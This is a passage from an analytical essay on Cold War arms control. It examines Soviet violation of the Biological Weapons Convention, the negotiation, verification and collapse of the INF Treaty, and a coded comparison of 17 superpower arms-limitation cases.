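In September 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological facilities. British and American teams went to civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, where they found substantial infrastructure that had no commercial purpose and still had links to the Russian military. Russian teams visited American companies in return, and Russian state radio then accused one, the drug company Pfizer, of producing biological weapons.

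The Russian Defence Ministry's laboratories were the main difficulty in the talks. In May 1995 Russia agreed in principle to let foreign visitors into them that August, but the visits did not take place. The talks ended in 1996. Yeltsin had promised to dismiss the officers who ran the programme but left them in their posts. After Vladimir Putin took over, the Russian government withdrew Yeltsin's admission and again said that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

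The United States has never declared the matter closed. In April 1996 the Defense Department wrote that Russia might be keeping a capability to produce biological agents. Since 2021 the State Department's yearly compliance reports, most recently *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), have gone further and assessed that Russia has an offensive programme, in violation of the BWC. Outsiders cannot easily check this assessment while the military laboratories remain closed to them. Secrecy also makes ordinary accidents look suspicious. In October 2026, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026), Washington warned Moscow that it was failing its international health obligations by withholding details about the death of a worker from a Siberian plague research centre. The reported warning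 did not allege a breach of the BWC.

### Signing is not complying

The best evidence of what Soviet officials intended when they signed is from Arkady Shevchenko, who advised the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and later defected. In a memoir that Leitenberg quotes, Shevchenko recalled that the military opposed any agreement on chemical or biological weapons, while Gromyko wanted one for propaganda. The military told the diplomats to go ahead, since "without international controls, who would know anyway?" The Politburo agreed. Shevchenko was writing more than ten years later, as a defector, but his story matches the dates of the programme's expansion. It also fits Domaradskij's claim that the high command had considered ending the programme, provided that the branch in charge of the weapons valued them and most other officers did not.

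If Shevchenko is right, governments do not need to share a low opinion of a weapon to sign a treaty that bans it. A government that means to keep its weapons whatever it signs compares only two things: what it gains from the treaty (G), such as its rival's restraint and some diplomatic credit, and the punishment it expects. If P is the cost of being punished and q is the chance of being caught and punished, it should sign when:

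G > q × P

The value of its own weapons does not appear in this condition, because it will have the weapons either way. Their value matters when it decides whether to comply. If a secret programme is worth W, after subtracting what it costs to run, the government should comply only when:

W < q × P

As an invented example, suppose the penalty for being caught, P, is 10 and the chance of being caught without inspections, q, is 0.02. A government then complies only if it values a secret programme at less than 0.2. The United States in 1969 would have complied, because it valued such a programme at roughly zero, or less after counting the expense, while a government that valued one at 1 would cheat. Better monitoring would raise the threshold, as in Coe and Vaynman's model.

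This suggests a narrower version of the low-value argument, in which every party to a treaty without effective verification must think the weapon almost worthless, or some will cheat. The Soviet case supports this quite strongly. Modest value to a few well-placed people was enough for Moscow to break the treaty, even if biological weapons were not central to Soviet war plans.

The Soviet programme is weaker evidence for the claim that rivals never keep treaties on valuable weapons, because a state had so little to fear from cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention. It does refute the claim that rivals sign treaties only on weapons they both consider marginal, since at least part of the Soviet government valued biological weapons, but the refutation is only formal because Moscow signed with no intention of giving them up.

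Another possible explanation is that Moscow signed in good faith and changed its mind later. American scientists first demonstrated the main techniques of genetic engineering in 1972 and 1973, and most of the Soviet facilities that broke the convention date from after 1972. A weapon that looked useless in 1969 could reasonably have looked promising in 1974. The Central Committee had approved the expansion before the signing, which counts against the strongest form of this explanation. But Moscow may well have accepted a separate biological treaty in March 1971 before it had decided on the expansion, and its estimate of the weapons' value probably kept rising as the science advanced. Low military value is a poor basis for a permanent ban if it reflects only the current state of a technology.

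### Would inspections have prevented it?

The rival explanation is that Moscow cheated because nobody could check. Shevchenko's story supports it, and Zilinskas lists the high probability of keeping the programme secret among the six factors behind the decision. A puzzle Leitenberg raised in 1996 also supports it. In its last years the Soviet Union gave up nuclear missiles, tens of thousands of tanks and the Warsaw Pact, all of which mattered far more to its military power than biological weapons, yet it kept the biological programme. On military value alone, one would expect the reverse. Differences in monitoring would explain the pattern, because inspectors could count the missiles and tanks but had no access to the laboratories.

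Leitenberg found no satisfactory explanation for the puzzle. Part of the answer may be that Washington had nothing left to trade. It reduced its own missiles in return for Soviet cuts, but it had given up its biological weapons twenty years earlier. If Moscow had disclosed its programme, it would have had to admit to breaking a treaty and received no matching concession. Habit probably also played a part. An American official who dealt with the Russians told Leitenberg that "it was easier for them to keep going than to change".

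The lack of inspections made cheating safe, but it does not explain why Moscow thought biological weapons were worth the money. The United States and Britain were bound by the same unverified treaty, and there is no good evidence that either secretly went on making them.

Detection did not end the programme either. By the spring of 1990, Washington and London had a senior witness and had confronted the Soviet government, which went on denying everything for almost two more years. The two governments kept their protests quiet while they were also negotiating with Gorbachev over Germany and arms reductions. Moscow's q in the formula, the chance of being caught and punished, stayed low even after the programme was detected. The prospect of US aid seems to have helped in 1992. Leitenberg notes that the US Senate had made aid for dismantling Russian strategic weapons conditional on the president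 certifying that Moscow was committed to complying with its arms control agreements. Even then, Russia opened only the civilian half of the system.

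## Whether the INF Treaty removed missiles that mattered

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and it was the first superpower agreement to eliminate a whole class of nuclear weapons. Soviet crews blew up nuclear missiles in front of American inspectors while Soviet officials were still hiding their biological weapons. The argument that countries gave up only weapons of low military value can explain this treaty only if the missiles mattered less than they seemed to.

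### What the missiles could do

The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20 missile in 1977 to replace fixed-site missiles from around 1960. The SS-20 travelled on a heavy truck and carried three warheads that could hit separate targets up to 5,000 km away. It could reach every European member of NATO but hardly any of the United States. West European governments feared that Moscow could threaten them without threatening American cities, and that Washington might not risk those cities to defend Western Europe.

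In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 108 American Pershing II missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe from 1983, and to offer talks in the meantime. Both types were mobile. The cruise missile was like a small pilotless aircraft. It flew low to avoid radar and took nearly three hours to fly its full range of 2,500 km. The Pershing II could fly 1,800 km in roughly ten minutes, about a third of the time a missile would take from the United States. As it came down, its radar compared the ground with a stored image and steered the warhead to within a few dozen metres of the target.

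Soviet leaders thought the Pershing II could destroy their command posts before they could order retaliation. Gorbachev called the missiles "a gun pressed to our temple", according to Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*. American specialists thought the missile lacked the range and accuracy for such an attack, but Soviet leaders never believed them.

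Much less strategic thinking went into the SS-20. Vitaly Kataev, who worked on military industry for the Communist Party's Central Committee, told American interviewers that a handful of senior officials had approved it without expert advice, under heavy pressure from missile designers and factories.

The table lists what each side destroyed, including missiles in storage. The figures come from the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), and most of the ranges from the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit*.

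| Missile | Range (km) | Warheads per missile | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-20 (Soviet) | 5,000 | 3 | 654 |
| SS-5 (Soviet) | About 4,000 | 1 | 6 |
| SSC-X-4 cruise missile (Soviet, never deployed) | About 3,000 | 1 | 80 |
| SS-4 (Soviet) | 1,900 | 1 | 149 |
| SS-12 (Soviet) | 900 | 1 | 718 |
| SS-23 (Soviet) | 500, but disputed | 1 | 239 |
| **Soviet total** | | | **1,846** |
| Ground-launched cruise missile (US) | 2,500 | 1 | 443 |
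| Pershing II (US) | 1,800 | 1 | 234 |
| Pershing IA (US) | 740 | 1 | 169 |
| **American total** | | | **846** |

### From the zero option to the treaty

In November 1981 Reagan proposed the zero option, under which NATO would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its intermediate-range missiles. Talks opened in Geneva later that month. Few people expected Moscow to agree, because it would have given up hundreds of existing missiles in exchange for planned ones. Perkovich writes that Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, persuaded Reagan to make the offer partly because an administration that wants new weapons sometimes has to look interested in arms control before Congress will pay for them.

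In July 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise on a walk in the woods near Geneva. The United States would give up the Pershing II and be allowed 75 cruise missile launchers in Europe, and the Soviet Union would be allowed 75 SS-20 launchers there. Both governments rejected it. The first American missiles arrived in November 1983. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on November 23, a day after the West German parliament voted to accept the Pershing IIs.

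Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, and the following January he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in stages. The first stage included eliminating the intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had drafted the plan with a few other officers. They expected the United States to refuse, but saw that if it agreed, the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in conventional forces while NATO lost its nuclear weapons in Europe.

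At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev accepted most of the zero option and agreed not to count British and French weapons, but he insisted on a single package that also cut long-range missiles and limited the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defence programme. He dropped that condition in February 1987. In April he agreed to include missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 km, and in July he offered to scrap both these and the intermediate-range missiles in Asia as well as Europe.

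West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles, which carried American warheads, were one of the last obstacles to the treaty. The United States refused to negotiate about an ally's weapons, so Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised in August to scrap the missiles once the superpowers had destroyed theirs.

### Evidence that the missiles mattered

To get the American missiles removed, the Soviet Union gave up many more warheads than the United States did. By the Los Angeles Times' count, the deployed missiles carried 1,575 Soviet warheads and 364 American ones, a ratio of more than four to one. The National Security Archive (2019), which has published many of the records from both sides, reports that Soviet officers accepted this because they thought missiles with such short flight times were the most likely to turn a local war into a general nuclear one.

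That is evidence of how much Moscow feared the American missiles, but little evidence of how much Washington valued them. Some senior Americans did value them. General Bernard Rogers, who commanded NATO's forces in Europe until June 1987, objected publicly to the zero option. NATO planned to answer an overwhelming conventional attack with nuclear weapons if it had to, and Rogers wanted to be able to strike Soviet territory from Europe. He argued that NATO had needed missiles for this even before the SS-20 appeared, because its aircraft might not get through Soviet air defences, and so it would still need the Pershing II after the SS-20 was removed.

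Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, wanted to keep some intermediate-range missiles with conventional warheads, but Reagan overruled him. In June 1987 the Pentagon also proposed shortening the range of Pershing IIs and giving them to West Germany.

NATO governments also had political reasons to value the missiles. Five had agreed to host them despite some of the largest protests in postwar Europe, and backing down would have suggested that Moscow could frighten the alliance into reversing its decisions. But this reason was strongest while the SS-20s were still deployed. If NATO could give up its missiles in exchange for the removal of the SS-20s, the five governments could claim success.

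The SS-23, a modern mobile missile that the Soviet army called the Oka, is the best evidence that a government gave up something its armed forces wanted. Soviet officers thought it fell outside the treaty because they had tested it only to 400 km. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, insisted on including it and warned that the United States would otherwise deploy similar missiles in Europe. Gorbachev gave way at a meeting on 14 April 1987. Savranskaya and Blanton found that he and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had kept Akhromeyev out of that part of the meeting and brought him in only to discuss long-range weapons.

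Sergei Sokolov, the Soviet defence minister, called the concession a "state crime". In May, Mathias Rust, a young West German amateur pilot, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the incident to replace Sokolov. Officers who kept objecting faced threats of party discipline, and some never signed the decision.

The officers' legal case was weaker than they claimed. In October 1987 a Soviet working paper put the missile's real range, with a modification, at up to 600 km and advised against telling the Americans. But the officers were genuinely angry at losing the missile.

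Whether this refutes the low-value argument depends partly on whose opinion of the missile counts. Gorbachev clearly thought the SS-23 added less to Soviet power than his officers believed. If only the leader's opinion matters, one could still say that he gave up a missile he considered marginal. But then the argument no longer predicts that the armed forces' attachment to a weapon will prevent an agreement.

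### Evidence that both sides could do without them

In 1987 the two superpowers together had about 60,000 nuclear warheads, by most estimates. The treaty covered missiles carrying 1,939 of these, or about 3%, and did not require the warheads to be destroyed. When the United States burned its first Pershings in September 1988, technicians had already removed and stored their warheads and guidance systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Destroys 1st Nuclear Missiles*.

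The treaty banned ground-launched missiles in the relevant ranges, whether nuclear or conventional. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* notes that it did not apply to missiles on ships and aircraft. NATO still had American bombers in Britain, submarine missiles assigned to its commander, and several thousand shorter-range nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could aim some of its long-range missiles at Western Europe. The Pershing II was the hardest missile to replace, because the submarine missiles of 1987 could arrive as quickly if launched from close to the coast but were not accurate enough to be sure of destroying a deep bunker.

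Soviet planners had also come to doubt whether nuclear weapons would help them win a war in Europe. Their doctrine called for armies to advance 150 km a day. General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that armies could not advance even 50 km a day across a nuclear battlefield, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. By the mid-1970s some planners had concluded that a nuclear war would destroy the Warsaw Pact's advantage in conventional forces. The SS-20 might still deter NATO from using nuclear weapons first, but it could suit the Soviet army quite well if neither side had such missiles in Europe.

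These arguments are compatible with the missiles having had real value. Suppose each government puts a value v on its own missiles and would pay t to be rid of its rival's. A mutual ban is worth signing when:

t > v

As an invented example, Moscow might value its own missiles at 4 and the removal of the American ones at 7, while Washington values its own at 3 and the removal of the Soviet ones at 5. Both would gain from the treaty, although neither would have scrapped its missiles alone. The actual bargain seems to have been similar, since Moscow feared the Pershing II more than most Americans valued it.

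This also explains why a supporter of the treaty might have wanted NATO to deploy the missiles first. The National Institute for Public Policy credits the agreement to the American deployment and the new Soviet leadership. That seems right, and the new leadership was necessary too, since deployment alone led the Soviets to walk out of the talks.

The INF Treaty went much further than SALT I. Moscow had refused the zero option for years and would have kept its SS-20s without the treaty, and NATO was still adding cruise missiles when the talks succeeded. This is strong evidence against the claim that rivals give up only weapons they think are worthless. It is weaker evidence that they will give up weapons their war plans depend on, because both sides could assign most of the same targets to other weapons.

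### Why "anytime, anywhere" became the factory gate

Satellites could count fixed silos, but INF missiles moved around, often at night. At the time of the summit, the Los Angeles Times listed only 20 deployed SS-23s, and the Soviet Union later destroyed 239. Some of those had been in storage, but the gap suggests that mobile missiles were hard to count from outside.

In the first round of talks, the United States had therefore demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", with access to almost any site connected with missiles. The Soviet Union refused, as it had refused foreign inspectors since the 1940s. In March 1987 it surprised the Americans by accepting the principle, and Gorbachev went further when he met Shultz in April. Yuli Vorontsov, the chief Soviet negotiator, pointed out that the American plan would keep inspectors at the factory gates, while his government would let them inside.

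By then American agencies had thought harder about what Soviet inspectors in the United States might learn about stealth aircraft, radars and manufacturing methods. Coe and Vaynman describe the internal debate in the appendix to their article. Officials nicknamed the original proposal "Fruit Loops" because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal factory. The CIA suggested doing without on-site inspections. In 1988 General William Burns, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Congress that anytime, anywhere inspection "unnecessarily places at risk U.S. national security interests".

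The hardest verification problem was a factory at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 km from Moscow. It had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railway wagons. The clearest difference was the length of the second stage, 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. The SS-25 also had a third stage.

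Under the solution described in an official American history, *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, up to 30 American inspectors could live outside the plant, watch its gates day and night and patrol its perimeter, but not go in. When a wagon large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile came out, they could weigh and measure it and take an image of the missile inside. Eight times a year they could also have a canister opened and look inside, so the Soviet Union could never be sure that an SS-20 disguised as an SS-25 would get past them.

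The imaging device was an X-ray scanner designed to reveal the size of the stages and as little else as possible. It was not yet working in June 1989, a year after the treaty came into force. Soviet officials later complained that some of its images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

Soviet inspectors had equivalent rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Both countries also checked each other's initial declarations, watched the missiles being destroyed and visited former missile bases at short notice. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes that allied governments also had to consent, because many of the missiles were in their countries. By June 1994, the Americans had carried out 452 inspections and escorted 270 foreign teams at their own and allied sites, not counting the permanent teams at the two plants.

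### Did the inspections make the treaty possible?

Coe and Vaynman argue that the missiles removed by the INF Treaty mattered. In the early 1980s, the American and Soviet governments both thought that effective inspections would expose too many secrets, but by 1987 both thought this risk was small. This change fits Coe and Vaynman's general theory of the transparency–security trade-off.

This explanation fits the American side well. Washington redesigned the inspections to reveal less, and the two governments were still arguing about verification in late November 1987, long after they had settled which missiles to destroy. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the talks could have failed for lack of a verification system that could detect Soviet cheating and still protect American secrets.

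The reason inspections became safer for Moscow is less clear. Soviet missile bases had much the same secrets in 1987 as in 1983, but Soviet agencies had reviewed their old fears and decided they were exaggerated. Shevardnadze told military leaders that inspections were harmless. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Akhromeyev objected that foreigners inspecting Soviet divisions in Europe would discover how weak and disorganised they were and "see all that shame", but the politicians outvoted him. Shevardnadze later wrote that opposition to inspections had mostly been an attempt to hide such failings. Some historians think Gorbachev welcomed inspections because they helped him monitor his own military industry.

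A government that no longer expects an attack has less to fear from foreign inspectors. Better political relations may therefore have caused the change that Coe and Vaynman treat as the explanation, which would partly support Gray's view that arms control follows politics. But relations were not warm in the spring of 1987. The US Senate urged Shultz not to make his April trip because of an espionage scandal about Marine guards at the American embassy in Moscow. The scandal turned out to rest on coerced false confessions. Jack Matlock, then the American ambassador, thought the Soviet offer on inspections itself became a symbol of growing trust.

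Military value also affected how strict the inspections had to be. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could hide some missiles, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge this. The risk was tolerable because a few dozen secret SS-20s would have added little to the thousands of Soviet warheads that the treaty did not cover. The total ban also helped, because a single test launch or sighting of a banned missile would prove a violation. The same monitoring might not have been enough if each side had been giving up its last nuclear weapons.

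### What else Gorbachev wanted

Gorbachev thought that the arms race was dangerous and that it was ruining the Soviet economy. The INF Treaty alone did little to help the economy, because the Soviet Union had already paid for most of the missiles and destroying the SS-23s was expensive. He wanted larger savings, and sought a treaty halving long-range weapons before Reagan left office. His government was also offering to cut conventional forces in Europe by a quarter. The long-range treaty, START I, was not signed until 1991.

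An argument mainly about American politics persuaded Gorbachev to negotiate on INF separately. In a memorandum of 25 February 1987, his adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote that the right was strong in Washington and that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, so Moscow needed a major initiative soon if it wanted any agreement with him. Yakovlev also warned that the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear tests and would look bad in Europe. The Politburo agreed the next day. Gorbachev had also become less worried about SDI, partly because Soviet scientists told him it would not work.

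Yakovlev implied that the necessary concessions would not harm Soviet security, which is close to the low-value argument. Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev had gone further in his diary in January 1986, writing that "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". If Gorbachev believed this, he had reason to discount the military value of almost all Soviet weapons. His changed view of the United States would then explain his willingness to sign much more than the particular features of INF missiles would.

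### How the treaty ended

Both sides finished destroying their missiles in May 1991. The treaty's inspections continued for ten more years, as planned, and ended in 2001.

Russian leaders began to complain about the treaty soon afterwards. In February 2007 Vladimir Putin said that several other countries, including North Korea, Iran, India and Pakistan, were building missiles that were banned only for Russia and the United States. That October the two governments jointly invited other states to join the ban, but none with a significant arsenal of such missiles did.

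In 2014 the US State Department announced that Russia had violated the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, and repeated this in its reports for the next four years. According to American intelligence, Russia had tested the missile, the 9M729, at long range from a fixed launcher, which was legal for a missile meant for ships or aircraft, and then over less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Each test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a banned weapon, which it was deploying by 2017. Russia said the missile's range was below the limit, and accused the United States of violating the treaty too, because American missile defence launchers in Romania could in principle fire cruise missiles.

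China never joined the INF Treaty. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that more than 90% of China's ground-based missiles would violate the treaty if China were a member. Donald Trump cited both Russia and China when he announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 km.

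Deployments took longer. In April 2024 the US Army brought its Typhon launcher, which can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, to the Philippines for an exercise and left it there. That July Washington and Berlin announced plans to station American missiles of this kind in Germany from 2026. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In August 2025 Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium on deploying such missiles, and in December Belarus announced that the Oreshnik was on duty there. Russia fired another Oreshnik at western Ukraine in January 2026.

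### Had the missiles regained their value?

Perkovich suggests that Russia may have cheated because the military balance had shifted against it since 1987. If the low-value argument is right, a treaty should fail once its members value the banned weapon again, and in some respects Russia and the United States did. Better guidance had made it practical to destroy airfields and headquarters with conventional warheads, so a government could expect to use these missiles in a war without starting a nuclear exchange. China had also built a large force of them, which Russia and the United States both had reasons to want to counter.

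The American evidence is mixed. Harris thought the treaty put the United States at a disadvantage in the Pacific. But in July 2017 General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate that the United States had no military requirement it could not meet while complying. The treaty still allowed similar missiles on ships and aircraft. The United States seems to have left mainly because Russia was breaking the treaty and China had never signed it, and the growing usefulness of the missiles made leaving more attractive.

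Russia's behaviour suggests that sea- and air-launched weapons are not adequate substitutes for ground-launched ones. Russia already had modern cruise missiles on ships and aircraft, but still thought a ground-launched version was worth a secret programme and a diplomatic crisis. Trucks are cheaper than warships and easier to hide. If ground-launched missiles mattered that much to Russia in the 2010s, the Soviet Union probably gave up more in 1987 than a count of the remaining warheads would suggest.

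Gaps in monitoring explain only part of the treaty's collapse. American officials dated the first tests of Russia's 9M729 missile to about 2008, after inspections had ended. But inspectors might have missed it anyway, since the permanent American team was at Votkinsk and a different company built the missile. American intelligence detected the violation without inspectors, and Washington then spent five years failing to persuade Russia to give the missile up. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, a few months before the first public accusation, and from then on neither government had much political reason to save the treaty.

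## What the agreements and failures show when compared

The superpowers gave up weapons with real military value under the INF Treaty, but one treaty cannot show how often military value, monitoring or any other factor decided whether they agreed. The table covers 17 cases from 1946 to 1993 in which both superpowers signed or discussed limits on their own forces. It leaves out the Non-Proliferation Treaty because that treaty did not require them to give up any of their own weapons.

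"Useful" means that the armed forces wanted a weapon but could carry out their war plans without it. Depth again means how much an agreement changed what the governments would otherwise have done. For the failures, it means how much the proposal would have changed. Notes in brackets explain the doubtful codings.

| Case | Believed value to Washington | Believed value to Moscow | Visible without inspectors? | Depth | Compliance |
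|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946–48 | Central | Central (no bomb yet, but a crash programme) | No | Deep | No agreement |
| Full test ban, 1958–63 | Central | Central | Not underground | Deep | No agreement |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Marginal | Marginal | No, but inspectors could go anywhere | Shallow | Kept |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Useful | Useful | Yes | Doubtful (tests moved underground) | Largely kept |
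| Missile freeze, 1964 | Central | Central | Not reliably | Deep for Moscow, which was behind | No agreement |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Marginal (but the Joint Chiefs wanted the option) | Marginal (but it was testing a partial-orbit missile) | Orbits yes, payloads no | Shallow | Kept, on a narrow reading |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Marginal | Marginal | Partly | Shallow | Kept |
| BWC, 1972 | Marginal | Doubtful (a few officials prized them) | No | Shallow for Washington, deep for Moscow | Moscow broke it |
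| SALT I, 1972 | Central | Central | Yes | Shallow | Largely kept |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Doubtful (Laird wanted it, but no war plan relied on it) | Useful | Mostly | Doubtful (Congress might not have paid for more) | Kept, except for one Soviet radar |
| Chemical weapons talks, 1976–80 | Useful | Useful | No | Deep | No agreement |
| Environmental Modification Convention, 1977 | Marginal (but used in Vietnam) | Marginal | No | Shallow | No known breach |
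| Anti-satellite talks, 1978–79 | Useful (but little deployed) | Useful | Tests yes, hidden uses no | Doubtful (terms unsettled) | No agreement |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Useful | Useful (more so to officers than to Gorbachev) | No | Deep | Kept for about 20 years |
| Conventional forces treaty, 1990 | Central | Central (but falling fast) | Partly | Deep (but the Warsaw Pact was collapsing) | Largely kept until Russia suspended it in 2007 |
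| START I, 1991 | Central | Central | Launchers yes, warheads no | Deep (but the Cold War was ending) | Kept |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Doubtful (little need left to retaliate) | Doubtful (large stocks, but no likely use) | No | Deep | Disputed (alleged Russian programme) |

### How well each explanation fits

Counting the cases requires turning each explanation into a crude rule. The table above has no column for danger or changes of opinion, so the counts for those two explanations depend more on judgement.

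| Explanation | Rule | Fits | Does not fit | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low value, strict | Rivals agree only on weapons marginal to both | 9 | 5: Partial Test Ban, SALT I, INF, conventional forces, START I | 3: BWC, ABM, Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Low value, allowing shallow treaties | On other weapons they agree on little or nothing | 10 | 1: INF | 6: Partial Test Ban, BWC, ABM, conventional forces, START I, Chemical Weapons Convention |
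| Shared danger | They agree on weapons that endanger both, and not on others | 6 | 7: Baruch Plan, missile freeze, chemical and anti-satellite talks, Antarctica, seabed, environmental modification | 4: full test ban, Outer Space, BWC, Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Monitoring | They agree where satellites, other sensors or acceptable inspections can reveal cheating, and not elsewhere | 12 | 3: Outer Space, BWC, environmental modification | 2: seabed, anti-satellite talks |
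| Changed judgements | They agree after at least one side has come to value the weapon less, and not otherwise | 8 | 5: Antarctica, Partial Test Ban, Outer Space, seabed, SALT I | 4: BWC, ABM, environmental modification, Chemical Weapons Convention |

The argument that agreement required low military value fits the cases well only if it allows for shallow treaties on valuable weapons. Even then, five of the ten cases it fits are failed negotiations, which cannot contradict a claim about what agreement requires.

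The weakest reading, that low value makes agreement more likely, has to be judged by success rates. The superpowers agreed in all four cases where the weapon was clearly marginal to both. Where it was useful or central, they agreed in 5 of 10, excluding three cases in which the weapon's value is doubtful. The difference fits this reading, but the sample is tiny and depends on what counts as a case. Counting the failed INF talks of 1981–83 and the talks on troops in central Europe as separate failures would change the second figure to 5 of 12.

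Shared danger fits the cases worst of the explanations compared, partly because the rule used to compare them is unfair to it. Danger gives states a reason to bargain but does not guarantee that they will agree. The treaties on Antarctica, the seabed and weather modification are a bigger problem for this explanation, because states agreed to them even though the danger was slight.

Monitoring explains more of the cases than any other condition, but the superpowers banned orbital bombs, germ weapons and hostile weather modification without a reliable way of checking compliance. Washington thought all three had marginal military value. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that such bans are possible, since a government with little to gain from cheating needs little monitoring. A combined rule, that rivals can limit a weapon if it is marginal to both or if they can monitor the limit safely, fits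 15 of the 17 cases. The Biological Weapons Convention and the anti-satellite talks remain unclear.

A rule that allows two routes to agreement will fit more cases, though. Five of the twelve cases that fit the monitoring rule also depend on inspections, and often the main evidence that those inspections were acceptable is that both governments accepted them.

### The anti-satellite talks of 1978–79

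Low military value might be sufficient for an agreement as well as necessary. A failed negotiation over a marginal weapon would best test this, and the anti-satellite talks look like one because so few anti-satellite weapons were in service. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *ASAT Arms Control* (1985), the United States had decommissioned its last nuclear-armed interceptors in 1975. The Soviet Union had an interceptor that Washington considered operational, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Space Weapons Race* (1983) maintained that neither side could yet threaten the other's vital satellites.

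Declassified American papers show that officials wanted the weapon much more than this suggests. In December 1976, President Ford's national security adviser, Scowcroft (1976), reported in *U.S. Anti-Satellite Capabilities* that a panel of consultants saw an "urgent need" to be able to destroy some Soviet satellites in low orbits. Moscow had begun using satellites to support its forces directly, and the panel concluded that the threat from those that could locate American warships was enough by itself to justify an anti-satellite programme.

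President Carter proposed limits in March 1977 while speeding up American military space programmes. His senior advisers could not decide whether a treaty should accept the Soviet lead. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* records that they asked for a study of the alternative, letting both sides keep testing until they were more equal. Brzezinski argued in his *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* that a firm American effort would make Moscow more likely to accept American proposals. After reading it, Carter approved planning for tests in space.

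The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons and by May 1979 were working on a joint draft. The hardest remaining issue, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, was a Soviet clause on "hostile acts". U.S. officials thought it would let either side attack a satellite simply by claiming that the other had acted first. The talks never resumed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

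The United States wanted an anti-satellite weapon partly because it didn't have one, and a permanent test ban might have kept it behind the Soviet Union. The number of weapons in service is therefore a poor measure of military value. Because the value of anti-satellite weapons was not low, this case cannot show whether low value is enough for an agreement.

### Coding value after the outcome

The low-value argument is circular because it would seem right whether the anti-satellite talks succeeded or failed. A historian could have explained a treaty by citing the nearly empty arsenals as proof that neither side valued the weapons, and can explain the actual failure by citing Scowcroft's "urgent need" as evidence that they were valued.

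The Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit could also have failed. In the early 1960s, Pentagon research officials considered such weapons far less attractive than ordinary missiles. Yet *The History of US Antisatellite Weapon Systems* reports that the Joint Chiefs opposed a separate ban in 1962, at least partly to keep the option of deploying them. The matter was settled only when President Kennedy intervened. If the Chiefs had prevailed, their objections would now seem obvious evidence that orbital weapons had high military value.

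The remedy is to judge military value only from papers written before the outcome, preferably using a coder who does not know how the talks ended. Such a coder is nearly impossible to find for famous treaties, and the codings above do not meet this standard. They are most reliable where secret American papers survive, as for the BWC. The Soviet codings are less reliable because historians often have to infer what Soviet leaders valued from what they later gave up.

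### Treaties that ask for little

A good compliance record can also mislead. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts other scholars' finding that states usually keep their treaties even when nobody enforces them, but argues that this mainly shows that states choose treaties they can easily keep. It gives the analogy of a school official who counts an orchestra's wrong notes and concludes that cutting rehearsals did no harm, when the orchestra has switched to easier music.

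In one example of the argument, two countries each have tariffs of 100%. To deter cheating on a 5% cut, each needs to threaten only two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, and even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

Downs and colleagues consider the arms control agreements SALT I and SALT II shallow. SALT II would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. They think the INF Treaty, the conventional forces treaty and START were deeper, but they are unsure by how much, because the Soviet political system, their basis for comparison, was disappearing.

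The table shows the expected pattern. Both sides kept, or largely kept, all five treaties that were shallow for both. Of the five that were deep for at least one side, only START I avoided a serious breach, a suspension or an unresolved accusation. The good record of the shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence that rivals would keep a more demanding promise.

### Negotiations that never began

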